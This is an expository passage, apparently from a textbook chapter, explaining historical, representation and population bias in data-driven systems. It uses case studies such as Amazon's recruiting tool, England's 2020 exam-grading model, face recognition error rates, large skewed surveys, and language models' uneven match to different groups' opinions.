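The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon built and then dropped. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon worked on programs to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

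By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". The team edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but it had no guarantee that the models would not use other terms in the same way. A model that draws on tens of thousands of terms can distinguish men from women in many ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

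In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool which looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That is only part of the explanation. If the models learned from past hiring decisions, there was also measurement bias, because those decisions were a poor measure of who could do the job. The shortage of women's CVs may have added representation bias. Dastin does not report what outcome the models were trained to predict, so outsiders cannot tell how much each bias contributed.

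The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said it returned results almost at random. It is also unclear whether anyone lost a job because of it. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up an old pattern through ordinary words, but we can learn little from it about how much harm this does.

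### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the coronavirus led the British government to cancel that summer's school exams, including A-levels, which most English students need for university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and to rank their students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Ofqual also worried that some schools had graded more generously than others, which would be unfair to students at the stricter ones. It therefore used a statistical model to bring each school's grades into line with its past results.

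For each subject, the model started from the grades that the school's students had earned in recent years. It adjusted them if the 2020 class had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes had. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order that teachers had ranked the students. In an illustration by Ofqual, 6 of a school's 89 students (6.7%) had got an A* over three years. With no adjustment, a class of 30 at this school would get two A*s, and the student whom the teachers ranked third would not get one, however well she might have done in the exam. If a school had no recent A*s, its share of A*s would start at zero before any adjustment.

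The past grades were real exam results. If poverty or bad teaching had lowered them, the model carried those effects forward accurately, which is historical bias. But the model also used other students' grades against a student at a weak school in 2020, whereas the lender uses an applicant's own bank balance. A school's record is a crude measure of what one student can do.

Ofqual's tests for unfairness could not have detected historical bias, because they compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with the gaps in 2018 and 2019. A model that reproduced every past gap exactly would have passed. Black students, for example, received an A or A* in 16.4% of their entries in 2019 and 17.7% in 2020, while white students received one in 24.7% and then 25.5%. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence that the process had introduced bias. (The 2020 gap doesn't measure the model's effect, since Black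 students also had lower average results in their earlier exams.) In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation accepted that the gaps had not widened, but noted that the past grades contained known differences between groups and that the authorities had held little public discussion of this before results day.

The model's treatment of small classes, rather than its use of schools' past results, probably helped private schools. No statistical model can reliably predict the grades of a very small class, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades where a school had few students in a subject. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, which may partly explain why their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

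The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted. The public was furious, and Ofqual gave way within days. Students received their teachers' grade unless the model's was higher, as Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* records. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models, and all three reissued grades based on what schools had submitted.

### Women's ages online and in AI-written CVs

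Language models learn from online text, so they too can carry historical bias, but only if that text records the world accurately. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested whether it does for one stereotype, that women are younger than men. Unlike most stereotypes, this one can be checked against a true value. According to the US census, there is no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

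In a study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, women appeared younger than men on every platform. The same association appeared in nine language models. In one, OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a job or social role was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

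So for most occupations the web distorts the workforce, which is not historical bias in the strict sense, where the records are accurate. In sales, for example, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, while Google Images showed men as older. The pictures of celebrities, however, accurately record whom the entertainment industry has chosen to make famous. On IMDb the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, based on their real ages from public biographies. Training data from the web therefore combines accurate records of an unequal industry with false impressions of most other occupations. The census comparison is limited to whole industries because the census does not give ages by sex for individual occupations.

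They then tested whether ChatGPT repeats the pattern. In June 2024 they had it write CVs for 54 occupations, using 16 male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. In the 34,560 CVs, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored the CVs from 1 to 100, it tended to give older applicants higher scores, and the advantage of age was greater for men, though young women scored higher than young men. The differences were small, with fitted scores for men and women of all ages between about 94 and 98, but a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list may act on a gap of one point.

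The ChatGPT model in that test, GPT-4o mini, is now old, and later research found that the direction of bias varies between models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A field experiment found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters at large American firms. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Most of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women over men. One of the newest, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

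Gao and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to correct their models after initial training caused the change, but they did not test this. If they are right, the history in the data need not determine what a finished model does, and a correction can overshoot. They consider a gap in either direction unfair.

Their audit held age constant within each pair, so it cannot show whether the link between women and youth has disappeared. Other work suggests that companies have corrected some stereotypes more thoroughly than others. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) interviewed chatbots for *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* and found them visibly careful about gender but often less so about old age. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates. The job titles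 did not differ significantly by gender, but the model described women as empathetic and men as strategic. Twenty-four profiles is a small sample, and *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) says that studies in this area rarely confirm that their tests could detect a bias if there were one.

### Pictures of chief executives and of soldiers

People disagree about whether a system that has learned from an unequal world should produce output that matches it, and they have argued about this in image search for years. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether 5% of the pictures in a search for "CEO" should show women, and note that Google had changed its results to show more women. They think the people affected should help decide, even if the decision departs from perfectly accurate data.

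One side wants systems to show the world as it is. On this view, a student who searches for pictures of chief executives and finds that half show women has learned something false, and may conclude that women are no longer underrepresented in these jobs. A company that adjusts the results also influences what the public believes, a power that few people gave it and few can check.

The other side answers that pictures influence the world as well as describe it. A girl who sees only men in the results may decide that the job isn't for her. Guilbeault and colleagues offer some evidence that images affect beliefs. They asked 459 Americans to search Google for occupations, pick images and estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than a control group that had searched for things like apples and guitars, while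 those who had picked a man guessed 0.64 years older. But participants chose their own images, so some of the difference may reflect what they already believed. They also made their guesses straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Where the web exaggerates an imbalance, showing the world as it is also requires changing the results. An earlier study, *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that women were even scarcer in online images than in census data, so a search engine could make its results for many jobs more accurate by adding women. The real disagreement is about whether to change results that already match the census.

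Google ran into the opposite problem in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people in the uniforms of German soldiers from 1943, and Google paused the chatbot's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google restored the feature later that year.

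Whether a system should depart from the record depends on the request, so the soldiers don't prove, as critics claimed, that it never should. A picture of a German soldier in 1943 refers to a particular army, and the facts about that army limit what the picture can honestly show. "A doctor" refers to nobody in particular. A picture of one invented doctor cannot be accurate or inaccurate about the share of women in medicine, though a thousand such pictures can leave a false impression. Someone who asks for an illustration isn't asking for a statistic, and showing a variety of people misleads nobody. Google's mistake was to apply a rule suited to generic requests to a request about a particular army. The search for "CEO" is harder because the user may be a student who wants the facts or a designer who wants a picture for a slide.

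### Remedies and their costs

The lender could also change the loan terms instead of only predicting who will repay under the current ones. Savings matter because they help people keep up payments in a bad month. Suppose the lender offered a payment break to anyone who lost a job, and this raised repayment among people without savings from 75% to 90%. The same 90% rule would then approve all 2,000 applicants. The records would still reflect the history, but it would no longer determine who gets a loan. The payment breaks would cost money, and they would work only if savings themselves help people repay and are not merely a sign of something else that does, such as a steady job.

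Public bodies could change the goal on a larger scale. NCLC proposes a public credit registry with a scoring model designed to reduce racial disparities. It is more doubtful about adding data such as rent payments to credit files, a popular alternative, because any financial information will still reflect unequal wealth, and a record of missed rent can seriously harm people who are already struggling.

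A lender that keeps its goal can instead adjust the thresholds or the data, for example by lowering the cut-off for the second group or reweighting the training records until the model no longer reproduces the old pattern. Either way, it has to decide who will be worse off. To approve 700 people from each group, it would have to accept 300 applicants without savings from the second group. Of these, 225 would repay and 75 would default, which costs the lender money and damages the defaulters' credit records. If it could make only 1,100 loans, equal approval rates would mean 550 for each group. It would refuse 150 people with savings in the first group and accept 150 without savings in the second, and defaults would rise from 55 to 85. Baumann identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

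The adjustment may still be right despite these drawbacks, because the lender's original rule also harmed the 450 reliable applicants in the second group whom the lender rejected. But American law generally bars lenders from using race in a credit decision, so an openly separate cut-off for each race would be hard to defend in court.

The last option is not to automate the decision. The Office for Statistics Regulation advises public bodies to consider whether a model is the right approach at all, even if its results would be technically "right". The 2020 grades strongly support this advice, because no model could have determined what a particular student would have written in an exam that never took place. The alternative, teachers' grades, was also unfair because the grades were inflated, and some schools inflated them more than others, but they were at least based on students' own work.

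In hiring, the case for returning decisions to people is weaker. In an American experiment published in 2004, one of those on which Gao and colleagues modelled their own, fictitious CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks from employers than those with typically Black names. Keeping a person in charge of a biased model may not help much either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated AI systems biased in favour of some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the system's recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer that abandons its model should therefore test its recruiters with the same paired applications that researchers use to test AI models.

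## Representation bias: too few examples of some people

Collecting more records does not remove historical bias, but it can often cure representation bias, which is a shortage of examples from some group.

### Why small groups get worse predictions

Estimates based on few records are uncertain. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain symptom have a disease, and a hospital's model estimates this rate from past cases. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n) for n patients. With 10,000 patients it is 0.4 percentage points. With 100 patients it is 4 percentage points, so the model could easily estimate the rate as 16% or 24%.

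This uncertainty depends on how many records the group has, not on its share of the total. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample of 2,000 patients includes only 100 of its members, while one of 200,000 includes 10,000. Suresh and Guttag therefore distinguish representation bias from what statisticians call selection bias, which is absent when the sample has the same make-up as the population.

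The group's share of the records matters too, because training minimises the average error across all of them. If a minority makes up 5% of the records, cutting its error by 19 percentage points improves the average only as much as cutting the majority's error by 1 point. If the groups need different rules and the model is too simple to learn both, training will favour the majority's rule however large the sample is. A more flexible model can often learn both, and then it is limited mainly by how many records it has from the minority.

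### How an average hides the failure

Suppose 95% of a population belongs to a majority group and 5% to a minority, and a model makes errors on 2% of the majority and 30% of the minority. In a test on 10,000 people, it makes 190 errors among the 9,500 people in the majority and 150 among the 500 in the minority. That is 340 errors in total, an error rate of 3.4%. The builder can truthfully advertise that the system is right more than 96% of the time, although it is wrong for 30% of the minority.

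A model's overall error can fall while the minority's results get worse. If a new version is wrong for 1.5% of the majority and 35% of the minority, its overall error is 3.2%, and a team that looks only at this figure will adopt it. In an entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane warns that builders can also overlook a minority when they choose a model's settings by its overall accuracy.

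Builders therefore need to report results for each group and for combinations of groups, since separate figures for women and for dark-skinned people can hide a failure that mainly affects dark-skinned women. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. No program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

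Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, so their results alone could not show that the training data was the cause. Microsoft, which made one of the programs, then balanced its data and quickly improved its results for Black women. This suggests that a shortage of examples was at least part of the problem.

Reporting error rates for each combination of traits requires a large test set. If a test includes only 20 people with a given combination and the model makes no errors on them, its true error rate for such people could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

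### Photographs and languages

Around the same time, Google researchers studied where the photographs in two popular training collections, ImageNet and Open Images, came from (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017, *No Classification without Representation*). They estimated that about 45% of the ImageNet pictures they could trace to a country came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. In Open Images, they could trace about 2 million of 9 million pictures, and six countries in North America and Europe accounted for 60% of those.

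Their model trained on a version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, or about 1,200 per category. If 2.1% of each category came from India, about 25 of the training pictures of bridegrooms were Indian.

To see what difference this made, the researchers asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures online from communities they identified with. Models trained on either collection recognised bridegrooms in these pictures much less often than bridegrooms in the standard test sets. The ImageNet model often labelled the bridegrooms in the new pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. For some other categories, results were similar across countries. The test may understate the problem because the participants used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers and so may have missed the pictures that classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

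Language models have a similar weakness in languages with little training text. In 2023 OpenAI machine-translated multiple-choice exam questions into other languages and tested GPT-4 on them. The model answered 85.5% correctly in English but 62.0% in Telugu, though some of the gap may come from translation errors. Telugu is an Indian language with about 80 million native speakers, but even a group that large can be underrepresented in the data.

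The gap has since narrowed. On a version translated by professionals, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba, a West African language, in August 2025. Models can do this well with relatively little Yoruba text because much of what they learn in one language carries over to others. But exams translated from English don't show whether a model writes natural Yoruba or can answer a question about Nigerian law.

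### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition programs score how similar two photographs are and declare a match if the score is above a cutoff. Builders train them on pictures of many people so that two pictures of the same person score high and pictures of different people score low. A program trained on few people from some group does not learn which details tell them apart, so it gives high scores to pictures of different people from that group. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, describes the extreme case of a program trained on pictures of only one Black person, which would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual.

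Representation bias should therefore appear mainly as false matches. Missed matches depend more on the quality of the photograph, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of regular tests of these programs by NIST, the American standards institute. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin makes it harder to match two photographs of the same person.

The tests still show large gaps. In March 2025 results analysed by FAS, the ten best programs falsely matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, on average, and women 4.6 times as often as men. The most accurate program falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, NIST's Patrick Grother presented results for another program, which, among men aged 20 to 35, made about one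 false match in 24,000 comparisons between men born in Poland and one in 1,550 between men born in Ghana.

Those are the rates for a single comparison, but a police search compares one photograph with thousands. At these rates, a search of 10,000 photographs of other men from the same country and age group would return an average of 0.4 false matches for a man born in Poland and 6.5 for a man born in Ghana. (This arithmetic applies only to programs that search by comparing photographs one pair at a time, and NIST notes that some do not.)

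It is unknown how much of the gap comes from training data, because companies keep their data secret. A 2011 study suggests training data plays a part, since it found that Western programs did better on white faces and East Asian programs did better on East Asian faces. But some experiments with balanced data still produced unequal results. The measurements are also imperfect, since photographs from different countries may differ in lighting and cameras, and visa files may contain wrong names. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, though he has an interest in reporting a low figure.

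In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the program that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. NPL photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split equally between six groups. In one set of searches, it left out the volunteer's own picture, so any match was false. The table shows how often these searches returned at least one false match at each of three cutoffs.

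| Person searched for | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.80 | Cutoff 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| White women | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a cutoff of 0.80, the false match rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%, which was not close to the rate for either the women or the men. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the program missed 8% of the people in the database. It missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

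Choosing a cutoff therefore means choosing between leaving more offenders unidentified and making more innocent people possible suspects. The innocent people at risk are those with a photograph in the database, and most of those falsely matched belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

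Better programs exist. The police were using an old version of Cognitec's software, and the company told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). NPL also tested a program by Idemia that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had chosen for a new matching service. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of cutoffs at which the program found every volunteer and made no false matches in any group.

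That result may not hold in police work. NPL found the perfect range on the same photographs it used for the test. Those photographs were mostly good, whereas police often have only a blurred image from a security camera. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, with more than 19 million custody photographs, which gives a program many more chances to find a lookalike.

NPL tested a Corsight program for live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three cutoffs considered. A difference can be real without reaching significance, especially in a small test. Essex Police had by then paused its own live system because of the risk of inaccuracy and bias, according to *Why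 data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

### From a false match to an arrest

The case of Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit, shows how a false match can lead to an arrest. A security camera had filmed a shop thief whose face was in shadow. Police ran the image through a face recognition program, which returned Williams as a possible match. They had no eyewitness, so they showed the video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Police arrested him a year after the crime without checking his alibi, and their chief later called the investigation sloppy.

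The employee seemed to confirm the match but added little evidence. Williams's picture was in the set because a program had found that he resembled the person in the video, and the employee, who had watched the same video, unsurprisingly saw the resemblance too.

Nobody can show that missing training examples caused this arrest. The program's training data is not public, and the image was so poor that a program trained on perfectly balanced data might also have failed. But representation bias changes the odds of such an arrest. If a program makes more false matches among Black people, more innocent Black people will appear in photo line-ups, and some witnesses will pick them.

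According to FAS, false matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, and others may never have come to light. People from well-represented groups are also at risk. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

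Officers may miss a program's mistakes even if they check every match, as police forces usually say they do. Programs tend to fail on the faces that people also find difficult, and people are worse at recognising faces of other races, perhaps because they too have seen fewer examples. New York's police treat a match only as a lead, yet they arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him from a line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. In Britain, police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that the program was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

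### Remedies, and when more data does not help

Adding more photographs of women fixed the smile detector. Adding data should also work in other cases where the labels are accurate and the new records contain information missing from the existing data. The gains shrink as the dataset grows, because halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

Adding records does little good if the labels are wrong or the features leave out what the model needs. For example, a program cannot recognise a face if the photo is too dark to show it, however many well-lit faces were in the training data. Adding more people of a kind the data already covers also helps little. A thousand more pictures of Indian film stars would teach a model little about Indian farmers.

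Equal numbers do not guarantee equal quality either. BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of photographs for training face recognition, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Researchers outside the project later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger, which might affect how well a program learns them. The four categories are also broad, so a collection could fill its Asian quota with Chinese faces and include hardly any Vietnamese ones.

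A team that can't collect more records from a small group can give the existing ones more weight. It can oversample, which means copying the group's records, or reweight, which means counting each error on those records several times. In the hiring example, where 95% of the records described men, training produced a rule with error rates of 10% for men and 40% for women instead of one with 12% and 10%. If each woman's record counts 19 times, the two groups have equal weight. The rules' average error rates become 25% and 11%, so training produces the second rule.

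Copying the small group's records or giving them more weight works when the problem is the group's small share of the average. It adds no information, so it cannot reduce uncertainty about the group. One hundred records copied 19 times still describe 100 people, and a flexible model may simply memorise them. Heavy weights also make the results less stable, because they depend more on a few people's quirks. With 1,900 men and 100 women, and each woman's record weighted 19 times as heavily as each man's, an average over all 2,000 records is only about as precise as one over 380 equally weighted records.

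Synthetic examples are useful when the builder knows something the data lacks. Darkening a photograph or turning it slightly doesn't change who is in it, so a program can learn from altered copies to ignore lighting and angle. An image generator that invents new faces is less reliable. If it was trained on the same 100 people, it has no information about how the rest of the group looks. Birhane also warns that synthetic data can amplify stereotypes.

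The remaining option is to use the system only where it works well. A clinic could use a model for adults and send children to a specialist, provided the specialist has time to see them. Otherwise, the children miss out on a benefit that adults get. A team could also refuse to launch until the model meets a minimum standard for every group. Birhane describes a similar approach, "leveling up", as a response to methods that make results equal by making them worse for the groups the system serves well.

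Restricting police searches makes more sense than waiting for perfect data, since even a balanced program will make false matches from bad images. Detroit's police must now find other evidence before they put a person identified by face recognition in a line-up. Montana and Utah require a warrant for a search. In November, the British government announced an independent watchdog and new safeguards in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

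### What collection costs the people recorded

Collecting data from an underrepresented group can wrong its members. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors gathering face images for Google had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta. Google wanted more dark-skinned faces so that face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone would work for more people. Workers told the newspaper that they had offered $5 gift cards and that supervisors had encouraged them to mislead people about what they were recording. Google suspended the collection after the report.

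Critics of face recognition had been urging companies to pursue this aim, but the method took advantage of people who badly needed five dollars. It was also avoidable, since NPL recruited its volunteers through acting agencies and the police cadets, and they gave informed consent. Recruiting this way is slower and more expensive, and it is easier to do for hundreds of people than for the millions of pictures used in training, which usually come from the web. Even NPL relied on police files for its 180,000 custody photographs.

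Being missing from the data can also give some protection to people who have good reason not to want a system to recognise them. The Chinese government uses face recognition to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Adding more photographs of Uyghurs to the training data would reduce false matches among them, but would also make it easier for the government to track each person.

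## Population bias: data from the wrong mix of people

A face recognition program trained on too few photographs of dark-skinned women can improve with more of them, but adding records does not correct population bias if they come from the same wrong mix of people.

In *Social Data*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019) count mismatches in "demographics or other user characteristics" as population bias and describe three common forms of it in social media data.

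Different people join different platforms. Men and city dwellers were once over-represented on Twitter compared with the American population, and women were over-represented on Pinterest. People also use the same features differently. On Twitter, Koreans replied to each other more often, and Germans tended to use more hashtags. A company that measured interest in a topic by counting hashtags would therefore overstate German interest, even if it had equal numbers of German and Korean users.

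Finally, researchers often have to guess who the users are, because most people don't state their age or education. A researcher studying the opinions of young graduates may use only people who name their university on their profile, but those people may differ from graduates who don't. In research that predicted users' politics, the choice of such a proxy group drastically changed how well the predictions worked.

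### What the wrong mix does to an average

Suppose a ministry uses a social platform to find out whether the public supports a new policy. Young people make up 70% of the platform's users but only 40% of the public, and old people make up the rest of each group. Whether or not they use the platform, 80% of young people and 30% of old people support the policy. The ministry would measure 65% support (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30), but the true figure is 50% (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30).

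Subtracting the second sum from the first, group by group, gives the error:

error = sum over groups of (share in data − share in target population) × group average

In this example, the error is (0.7 − 0.4) × 80 + (0.3 − 0.6) × 30 = 24 − 9 = 15 points. With only two groups, it also equals the gap in shares times the gap in opinion, 0.3 × 50. If young and old people agreed about the policy, the wrong mix would not distort the estimate, so the same dataset can be fine for one question and useless for another.

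The platform recorded both groups' views correctly, but an old person's view counts for half of what it should (0.3/0.6) and a young person's for 1.75 times what it should (0.7/0.4). A young person's view therefore counts 3.5 times as much as an old person's. With 1,000 users, the usual 95% margin of error is about 3 points either side of 65%. Adding a million users with the same mix of ages would shrink the margin to about 0.1 of a point, but the estimate would stay around 65%.

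A model that predicts each person's view separately can avoid this error. If it uses age as a feature and has enough records from both groups, it learns 80% for the young and 30% for the old whatever the mix. The wrong mix causes errors when the model lacks the feature that separates the groups, or when someone adds up the records to describe the public.

### When 250,000 answers are worth fewer than ten

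Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that is in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how much the answers differ. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the data, and it is close to zero in a random sample. The formula holds however people got into the data, as long as their recorded answers are true.

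Suppose the platform has 1 million users in a country of 100 million adults. Then f is 1%, the middle term is 9.95 and σ is 0.5, so an error of 15 points requires a ρ of only 0.03. Most researchers would ignore a correlation that weak, but it makes the million users about as informative as 11 people chosen at random. If the number of users doubles and the new users have the same mix of ages as the existing users, the middle term falls to 7, but ρ rises to 0.043 and the error stays at 15 points.

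Meng applied the formula to a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a ρ that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Size does help once the data cover most of the population, and at 80% coverage the middle term falls to 0.5. But a ρ of 0.05 would still make the data no more accurate than a random sample of 1,600.

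During the COVID-19 pandemic, surveys of vaccine uptake could be checked against American health authorities' vaccination counts, which was a rare opportunity. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared two very large surveys with those counts. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran one through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau ran the other, Household Pulse, with about 75,000 per round. By May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse by 14. In April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

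An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people did much better. Its error in mid-May was 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruits people by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to those who are offline, whereas the Facebook survey could reach only Facebook users. But two of the three other small polls that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy.

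In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They concede the overestimate but say they designed the survey to track changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays steady. By early May, its ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking. By summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as well.

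But the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The survey could still help officials decide which states most needed more clinics, but officials who used it to judge whether immunity was high enough to lift restrictions could have made a dangerous mistake.

### From a skewed mix to an unjust decision

Boston's pothole app, Street Bump, had a population bias because wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones. Suppose two districts have 100 potholes each, and the app detects 60 in the richer one and 20 in the poorer one. If the city divides 40 repairs in proportion to the reports, the richer district gets 30 and the poorer one 10. Every report is accurate, but the poorer district gets a third as many repairs despite having just as many potholes. Olteanu and colleagues warn more generally that policies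 based on such data may succeed only in rich, urban areas where data is plentiful.

Medical records have a similar gap, because they cover only patients who reached care. A health authority that decides where to build clinics by counting recorded cases will favour places that already have doctors. People who live far from a hospital or can't afford care appear healthy in its figures, since nobody has diagnosed them.

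A diagnostic model can also fail when a hospital's patients differ from those elsewhere. Suppose a city hospital trains a model on 1,000 people whom doctors referred for chest pain, 300 of whom have heart disease. A certain test result appears in 80% of those with the disease (240 people) and 10% of those without it (70 people), so the model gives a patient with this result a 77% chance of heart disease.

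A village clinic in another country then buys the model. Anyone with chest pain can walk in, and only 30 in 1,000 of these patients have heart disease. The result now appears in 24 sick people and 97 healthy ones, so the true chance that a patient with this result has heart disease is 20%. A doctor who trusts the model will send many healthy people for risky procedures. A model trained at the clinic and used in the hospital would underestimate the danger, and sick people might go home untreated.

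The mix can also change over time, even if nobody moves the system. If old people's share of the platform's users in the first example grew from 30% to 50%, measured support for the policy would fall from 65% to 55% without anyone changing their mind. The ministry might then drop the policy because it wrongly believed the public had turned against it.

### Whose opinions language models reflect

A language model first learns to predict words in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Its developer then adjusts it with the help of people, often paid raters, who judge which of its answers are better. Neither web authors nor raters are a random sample of the public, and recent studies find that models match some people's opinions better than others'.

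In the US, the clearest differences are political. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people to judge chatbots' answers on political issues. Liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, with Grok the exception. The gap was largest for GPT, whose average approval score was 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Results varied a lot between issues.

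Models are also worse at predicting the opinions of some groups than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested three models on a survey question about vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong by an average of 1.62 answer categories for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats, and GPT-5.4-mini by 0.86 and 0.61. On another question, all three models were least accurate for people aged 56 and over. Some of these gaps may arise because members of some groups disagree more among themselves, which makes them harder to predict. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that every model it tested predicted the preferences of people with a college education better than those of people without one.

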